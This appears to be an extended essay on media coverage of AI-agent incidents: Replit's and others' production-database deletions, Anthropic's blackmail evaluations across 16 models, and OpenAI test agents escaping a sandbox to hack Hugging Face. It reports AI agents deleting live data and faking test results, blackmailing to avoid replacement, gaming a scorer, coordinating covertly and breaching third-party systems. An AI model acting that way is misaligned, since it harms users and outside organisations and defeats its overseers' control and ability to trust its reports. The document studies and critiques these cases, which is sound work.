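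Most reports mentioned the shared database only in jargon, in the list of fixes. Tom's Hardware, for instance, quoted Masad's promise of "automatic DB dev/prod separation" without explaining that the agent had been testing changes on the same database that held live records. One of its readers asked why the AI had access to live databases. That was the most important question about the incident, and most of the coverage didn't give readers enough information to answer it.

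### What "panicked", "lied" and "went rogue" imply

Each of these words suggests a cause. "Panicked" implies a lapse under pressure, which a steadier model might avoid. "Went rogue" implies that the agent escaped someone's control, although it was using access that Replit had given it. "Lied" implies that the agent knew the rollback would work and meant to hide it. According to TechTarget, Masad gave a more mundane explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

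Readers who accept a description of the agent in human terms will probably look for the fault inside the agent. Such descriptions draw attention away from Replit's decision to let an experimental tool write to live data, and from Lemkin's decision to trust it with real records. Masad's statement that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" was more informative than most headlines, because it attributed no motive to the agent and showed that something meant for testing had reached live data.

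The word "lied" can still be a useful warning to check an agent's reports. The fake test reports made the agent's work look better than it was, and users need to know that this can happen, whatever the cause. Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie" and that he would now challenge what the agent told him. But the word can also lead people to assume a motive that nobody has established.

It is unclear how much the wording added to public distrust. Manoli and colleagues found that deliberate sabotage by one assistant lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but Longoni and colleagues found that ordinary errors also spread distrust, so a drier account of Lemkin's case might have done some of the same damage. Accurate reporting sometimes used dramatic language too. Fast Company, in an article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reported that Replit had recovered the data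 and that this was not a catastrophic software failure, but also wrote that the agent had "gone full HAL 9000", after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would conduct a postmortem. He also said the company had started separating test databases from live ones over the weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change it. If a user publishes an update that might remove live data, Replit flags the change and waits for the user's approval.

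This fix addressed the cause of the deletion. The same mistaken command would now destroy test records instead of live ones, even if the agent ignored an instruction. But the fix took time to reach everyone. SaaStr reported that Replit would migrate existing apps automatically, though according to the documentation, some older apps may still keep test and live data in one database.

The other changes were more partial. According to Replit's release notes for *August 1, 2025* (2025), the agent gained access to the company's documentation, and a redesigned screen made test and live databases easier to tell apart. Access to the documentation should prevent another false answer about rollbacks, but it would not stop an agent from inventing test results. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced Plan mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent before it starts building. SaaStr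 had welcomed the idea in advance but doubted that it would truly enforce a code freeze, since the agent can still make unwanted changes once the user lets it resume building.

Replit had been planning the main fix, separating test and live databases, before Lemkin's database was deleted. An earlier Replit post on safe vibe coding announced the change, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. Neon, which then supplied Replit's databases, linked to that post in an article that also explained how Replit's checkpoints saved both code and data. The scandal seems to have sped up a change the company had already chosen, much as the *60 Minutes* broadcast did with the phase-out of Alar.

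Software teams have long kept test and live data apart because people make mistakes too. That makes Replit's quick response look less impressive, since its customers had been exposed to a well-known hazard until one of them complained in public. Richard Bird, chief security officer at the software company Singulr AI, told CPO Magazine that it was "unconscionable" to add such a basic safeguard after 30 million users had signed up.

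It is less clear whether Lemkin's case led other toolmakers to change their products. Replit could impose the separation because it supplied both the agent and the database. A coding tool that runs on a customer's computer can often use any password or access key it finds there, so its maker cannot protect the customer's live data in the same way.

### Later deletions

That weakness featured in a widely shared story in April 2026. PocketOS, a startup, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The startup's founder, lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, using a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The founder wanted readers to look past the "surface story" to failures at two vendors, but also said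 that the agent had produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken.

Retellings repeated the confession but confused the companies' roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, put an apology in the headline and described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", although Anthropic only supplied the model. Smith's later version, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), said the agent had found a key for Amazon's cloud service, although the founder's post names Railway. These errors matter because readers need to know which company's safeguards failed.

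PocketOS was one of several such cases:

- Days after Lemkin's posts, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out, as the engineer Vanlightly recounts.
- In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 2.5 years of data and the backups of an online course community, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).
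- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The Russian headline quotes the AI as saying that the database is destroyed and that it is to blame.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

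People read these stories partly as new evidence and partly as repeats. In August 2025, ITPro cited Lemkin's case alongside a second incident to explain why developers were wary of coding assistants. Trend Reader's *An AI Coding Agent Wiped a Production Database* (2026) retold the Replit story in the week that PocketOS made news, with no indication that it was nine months old. Someone who saw both stories could easily have mistaken the Replit deletion for another new incident.

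In the later cases, PocketOS and the course community lost backups as well as live data, which made Lemkin's rollback less reassuring. The later cases also involved other companies' tools. In most of these cases, an agent was able to destroy important data without anyone approving the command, so people were right to extend their concern from Replit to any agent with that kind of access. The cases give much less reason to worry about an agent that can only read data or work on a copy.

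The reports also do not show that agents have become more likely to delete data. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved, but the count has no denominator. Wider use alone would produce more such stories, and journalists may also cover a deletion more readily once readers are familiar with similar cases. The reports are consistent with a rising rate of deletions, a steady rate with rising use, or even a falling rate if use is growing faster than the rate is falling.

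Headlines about the same incident could lead readers to different conclusions. When Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* called it "a terrifying warning about AI agents". SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A programmer can act on the second headline by testing how an agent handles such links.

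No law or official guidance has a documented link to any of these deletions. The OECD recorded two of them in its monitor, but each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The clearest consequence was a change Replit made to its own product.

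## Claude's blackmail test of May 2025

In May 2025, two months before Jason Lemkin lost his data for a day, another alarming story about an AI agent spread widely. Anthropic had released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how a company tested a model and what it found. In one of the tests, Claude resorted to blackmail, but nobody lost anything because researchers had invented the victim.

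### The scenario

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before it starts work, the researchers told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

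Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that its values were different.

When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred to email pleas to the people deciding whether to replace it. The researchers therefore designed a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to the system card, such extreme acts were rare and hard to provoke in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and did not appear to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts".

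Other findings in the card bore more directly on public safety. Early versions of the model would readily do things like plan terrorist attacks when prompted, a fault Anthropic said it had largely fixed with further training. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often in some situations that Apollo advised against releasing that version. But the blackmail made a better story and was the detail that got widespread attention, as Anthropic noted a month later.

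### Sixteen models

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent overseeing a fictional company's email. In the main version, the system prompt gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned that Kyle Johnson, an executive who was having an affair, planned to replace it that day with a system that had the opposite goal.

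The emails ruled out the honest alternatives. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. The table gives some of the blackmail rates, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only |
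|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | About 0% |

Anthropic also ran a control version with no threat and no conflict, and in that one no model blackmailed anybody.

Blackmail rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to roughly zero when it had no goal to defend, while a small addition to the main prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's from zero to 12%. When explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37% of runs, down from 96% without that instruction.

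In another variant, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic took this as a sign that artificial tests might understate the problem, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a decision. Based on these figures, Claude blackmailed in at most 30% of the 500 runs overall, so adding a few lines to the prompt cut the rate to roughly a third of its usual level, or less.

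Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and had forced every model to choose between failure and harm. It also said that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have prompted the models to connect them. In a still more artificial version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could cause the executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Seven of the ten models in the published results did so more than half the time. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect these situations to be common.

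### What newer models do

The 2025 rates no longer describe Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures mainly to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of a model using tools such as email. They think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the text it had learned from, much of it probably science fiction. Two results support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Training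 a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced its misconduct.

A score of zero can be misleading too. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 then scored near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Zeros from later models are better evidence, although their training data probably included descriptions of the test.

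A model may also stop blackmailing without becoming safe in other ways. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models almost never blackmailed before or after extra training on apparently harmless examples of agents at work, but the training raised their rate of leaking confidential information from 4.6% to as much as 15.5%.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with an AI experiment it had objected to. Ten of the other eleven models never tampered secretly, although many interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues stress that these are "not real-world incidents". They also warn against ranking models by the results, because they tuned the scenarios to particular models and different scenarios might have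 revealed failures in others.

### How the test became an event

The Decoder ran a headline that Claude had "blackmailed an engineer", although Claude did not blackmail any real person. Other outlets were clearer. Fortune (2025) described a "fictional test" at the top of its report. Axios limited its headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), to what the model was able to do, and explained in the article that the emails were fictional.

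The percentages also changed meaning as they spread. The 84% and 96% figures are each the share of runs in which one model blackmailed in one scenario. VentureBeat's headline gave the blackmail rate against executives as "up to 96%", the top of a range that started at zero. Smith, in *Anthropic Study*, an article labelled as AI-generated, announced that "96% of AI Models Chose Blackmail", turning a share of runs into a share of models. The true share of models happens to be close, since 15 of the 16 blackmailed at least once in the main version. But the headline obscures how rarely some did so, such as GPT-4o, which refrained in 85 of 100 runs.

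Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an agent will blackmail someone in ordinary use. That would require multiplying the blackmail rate in each situation by how often the situation arises, which the test did not estimate. If one deployment in a million gave a model the same secret, threat and lack of alternatives, a 96% rate would produce about one attempt per million deployments. If the situation arose a thousand times as often, there would be about a thousand attempts. Much of what agents do probably looks more like the control version, in which the rate was zero.

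Some reporters included this context, though often much later in the article than the 84% figure. PC Gamer put the figure in its headline and then said it "requires context". When Fortune (2025) covered the 16-model study, it quoted the warning that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. Such details are easily lost when people pass a story on, as Moussaïd and colleagues found in their chains.

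Some accounts of the test still left out important context a year later. On Fox Business in April 2026, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", although the researchers had given the models access to the emails. The next month, Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) repeated the old figure in its headline and presented the testers as the victims, although its text correctly described a fictional engineer. A user of the forum Free Republic reposted the article that August, when newer Claude models had been scoring zero for months.

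### Apes, actors and existence proofs

Some of the drama came from Anthropic's own wording, which attributed the models' behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, object to this kind of language. They compare research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting the right signs.

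Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to deceive a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that frightening cover stories make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model given contradictory instructions may waver whether they concern shutting down or which dessert to recommend, but only the shutdown result would be cited as a threat to humanity.

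Critics of the blackmail test say it shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how inclined they are to do so or how common such behaviour would be in the world. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but does not rob anyone after the show.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the June study. Anthropic repeated each scenario 100 times, ran a control, and tested models it had not used to design the prompts, so its evidence was stronger than an anecdote. The objection about frequency is correct, but Anthropic had already conceded most of it.

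The usual reply is that a test built to provoke failure shows what is possible, not how often it happens. Researchers who had earlier shown an AI trader concealing insider dealing called their example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about likelihood. An existence proof of blackmail is still enough to refute any claim that safety training reliably stops a model from using secrets against people.

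The comparison with actors is also less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that plays a villain while connected to a real email account sends a real email. The risk depends on whether real situations ever resemble the fiction closely enough to prompt the model to play that role, which this test cannot establish.

### In Congress and on television

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified before a House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark mentioned the blackmail finding in his opening statement and called for tighter export controls and a stronger federal ability to test AI models. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies like his publish such research and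 should do more of it. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

The hearing delighted people who wanted Congress to take advanced AI more seriously. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford called Dunn's reply "perfect" and the hearing the most serious discussion of its kind in congressional history. The blogger thezvi, who fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic for everyone, complained that Clark had been too soothing, since publishing research doesn't explain why nobody should worry. Legislation is harder to trace to the test. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at the hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, but he prefaced the announcement with a remark about an OpenAI scientist wanting to build a bunker.

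Opponents of regulation used the finding to argue that Anthropic was frightening people for its own benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the general charge in October 2025, accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means shaping rules to suit one company at its rivals' expense. Sacks was in effect describing Anthropic as an availability entrepreneur. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

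He discussed the blackmail study in response to claims such as Atkins's in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that the model was following a form of instruction, and that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

Sacks was right that the researchers had kept revising the prompts to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's account confirms this, though it does not give the number he cited. His claim about instructions is much weaker, because no prompt told a model to blackmail anyone, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37% of runs when instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage.

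It is no longer easy to claim that nothing similar happens outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues cite an AI agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. This was a real agent's attempt to coerce a real person, although it involved no stolen secret or threatened shutdown, and one case is little evidence of how often such attempts occur.

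Anthropic does stand to gain from talk of danger. Clark argued at a congressional hearing that government standards for safety and reliability would help American companies sell AI abroad (U.S. Congress, 2025). But the study made Claude look as bad as any rival's model, so it was poor advertising for Claude. Anthropic also published the code so that others could check the results. A self-interested company can still report a true finding, so Sacks's complaint is a better reason to look closely at the study's design than to ignore its result.

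### The cost of publishing

Companies that publish unflattering tests invite alarming headlines that less open companies avoid. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a full safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing reports on their new models. A missing report may annoy specialists, but it doesn't lead to headlines about blackmail. Over time, this difference in coverage could lead companies to test less or withhold their results.

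Anthropic, at least, disclosed more over time. The system card for Claude Opus 4 was already 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its predecessor's, according to the programmer Willison. After the blackmail headlines, Anthropic published the 16-model study and later the account of how it had retrained Claude. It also began issuing risk reports every three to six months, including *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October 2026, Anthropic presented *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) as part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave.

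That growth doesn't rule out a deterrent effect from headlines, because other pressures were increasing too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) came nine days after a disclosure by OpenAI. By October, the White House required disclosure, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). More reports also don't necessarily mean more detail. The October report withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. And one company's record can't show how many results others have kept private.

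Stan's headline shows that there was still a penalty for openness. The cases in Anthropic's October report involved real websites, some run by US government agencies, so the headline was about real events, though Anthropic judged that they had "minimal real-world impact". The July incidents also began as tests. Researchers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Readers who learned from the blackmail story that frightening AI tests are fictional could easily dismiss incidents like these.

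A rule requiring every developer to run and publish comparable tests would reduce the advantage of not publishing, but it would not guarantee that companies find their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Staff found the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering files to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

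## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: coverage and public opinion

In July 2026, a safety test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, harmed a real company, whereas Claude's blackmail victims were fictional. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

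### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have in order to find the limits of the models' ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

After the intrusion, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's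 servers, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, and the trouble usually began with agents assigned to those. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved.

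Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

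OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI had to rebuild an internal service that the agents had overloaded, but it resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and connected that activity to the disclosure the following day.

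### Why 7% is not a failure rate

On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

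The 7% figure (700 out of 10,000) does not show that 7% of agents will attack somebody if left alone, even though it appears to supply the denominator that most viral stories lack.

The number of runs launched is uncertain. METR's August report put it at "tens of thousands", across several models. If it was 30,000, the share falls to 2.3%. The two figures may count different sets of runs.

More importantly, the 700 agents influenced one another's decisions. One agent found a way into Hugging Face and shared it, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 7% chance of attacking, a repeat of the test would almost always produce between 650 and 750 attackers. Because these agents recruited one another, a repeat might produce none or several thousand, so for estimating a rate, the intrusion is closer to one event than to 700.

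The conditions were also very unusual. The agents were doing hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with safeguards off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In Redwood Research's summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for only about 5%. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

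The true rate in ordinary use may still not be negligible. The technical report describes an agent in May that had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried to break into an internal service to reach the internet. Office workers often give agents tasks with missing files, so one of the conditions behind the July attack is common. Estimating how often agents respond like this would require a count of such tasks in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on.

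The METR report contains another 7% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents already on the message board, and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, all on a small scale. This figure does not measure how many agents attacked Hugging Face.

The intrusion shows that the test environment OpenAI had described as "highly isolated" was not, and that agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to.

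### From an unknown attacker to a rogue AI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not yet know whose system it was, so the early coverage was about an unknown attacker with a new kind of tool. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, written for security specialists, reported that the company had not identified the model behind the agents. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack.

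OpenAI's announcement the next day changed what the story was about. One of the best-known companies in the world had lost control of the agents, and no criminal was directing them. OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and headlined its account *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

General news outlets used the word "rogue", which did not appear in OpenAI's post. On 22 July the German broadcaster DW published Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), based partly on reports from three news agencies. OpenAI's post had described several models, not one. In early August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* also said that a model "went rogue" and had acted "on its own". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the episode "very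 weird and unprecedented".

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that “rogue” makes good headlines but treats software as a person and hides other important issues. The word does fit this case better than Replit's, because OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to contain them. But it is misleading if it suggests that the agents had abandoned their assignment, since they were trying to pass the test. It also leaves out the people who kept the test running.

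By late July, journalists were pressing for basic facts. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about it the day before. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 27 July. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post on 28 July but did not publish its full technical report until 26 August, more than a month after the "rogue" headlines.

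Later retellings had better numbers available but still reported some of them imprecisely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that "thousands" of agents had shared the message board, days after METR had counted about 1,200. A website called *The Hugging Face Incident* condenses the story into a memorable countdown in which 1,200 agents "broke out", 700 attacked, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, three considered warning humans and none did. The 700 matches METR's figure, but METR's 1,200 were agents that used the message board, which is not the same as breaking out. The 20 and the three are minimums drawn from an incomplete set of transcripts, as the site partly acknowledges.

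### What later reports corrected

Several widely repeated details turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Forlini (2026) reported some of the corrections in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but the article also contained a claim that OpenAI's August report undermined.

| Early claim | Later account | Source of the later account |
|---|---|---|
| The agents took "tens of thousands" of actions against Hugging Face | They took about 17,600, and most failed | Forlini |
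| A "pre-release" model took part | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | OpenAI |
| The agents hacked Modal Labs, a cloud company | They used an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers ran | Forlini |
| The agents wanted to steal the test's answers | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Wijk and colleagues |
| The AI "didn't know it was hacking" | Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, and continued | OpenAI |

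The first three corrections made the incident look smaller, but the last two made it look more troubling. An agent that writes that it may be attacking a third party without permission and then carries on is more worrying than one that stumbles into another company's servers while looking for an answer, even though a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

The August reports also showed that the problem had started earlier and lasted longer than the first coverage suggested. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May, and after the attack on Hugging Face they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The technology newsletter Platformer ran a column in response, headlined *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Anyone who had stopped following the story in July would have thought the incident less serious than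 it was, even though some details had been exaggerated.

### Capability, danger or negligence

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) sorts the reactions into three groups. Some people saw an impressive demonstration. Delangue, whose company was the victim, found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" Others agreed that the models were very capable and found this alarming. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

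A third group, including many security specialists, blamed OpenAI's engineering. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research said that a model escaping its sandbox, the sealed environment for a test, could equally be described as someone building the sandbox wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

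Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, sides mostly with this third group and concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". That is too simple, because OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, and they got out by finding flaws unknown to both OpenAI's developers and the software's makers. But OpenAI had deliberately removed other safeguards, which made the barrier around the test more important. The August reports considerably strengthened the charge of negligence by showing that staff had seen signs of the same behaviour in May and June.

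These readings are more compatible than the arguments between their supporters suggest. The agents' ability to get through the barrier was real even if the barrier was weak, and the company is still responsible for failing to watch them. In Combs's article *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that advocates AI regulation, compared the incident to a chemical company's strongest product eating through its container and spilling into a town. People would then demand accountability and better containers rather than marvel at the chemistry.

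Each reading leads to a different remedy. Klonick worries that people who think the machine is too powerful will ask for an off switch, even though the failure was in a company's internal testing, which most AI rules do not cover. Someone who thinks only about negligence may wrongly assume that a competent company would have nothing to fear from the same agents.

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The label is reasonable because the escape disproved an assumption about isolation and investigators traced some of its causes. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing its systems, and that these attempts became more common during the run. Any developer that trains agents in a similar way has reason to check for the same problem.

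### Was the apology an advertisement?

Klonick argues that OpenAI's first account "doubles as an advertisement". In her view, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and presented its own failure as proof that its models were astonishingly capable. OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to its models. Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the attack. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's boasts at face value and so helps promote its products.

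The 21 July post gives this some support. It refers to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", shows a chart of models' hacking performance and encourages other security teams to apply for access. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She particularly objected to the word "partnership", since Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Their complaint is partly that OpenAI played down its responsibility, which is compatible with Klonick's complaint that it played up its models.

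The cruder version of the charge, that the attack was a publicity stunt, is hard to believe. Klonick quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who told people making the charge that the attack "was not a marketing pitch you morons". In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic called the idea ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. The columnist concedes that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the gain would outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. Williams had also asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again, a doubt that companies usually don't want their publicity to raise.

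OpenAI's later disclosures also fit the advertising theory less well. They describe agents that interfered with one another's work, spent days on a check that did not exist and failed to improve their scores, and staff who missed or dismissed the warning signs. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left most of that out.

However, OpenAI kept some control over what outsiders could examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7–13 July. OpenAI's security failures and its own investigation were out of scope. The company could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their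 conclusions beyond what they note in the report. They acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

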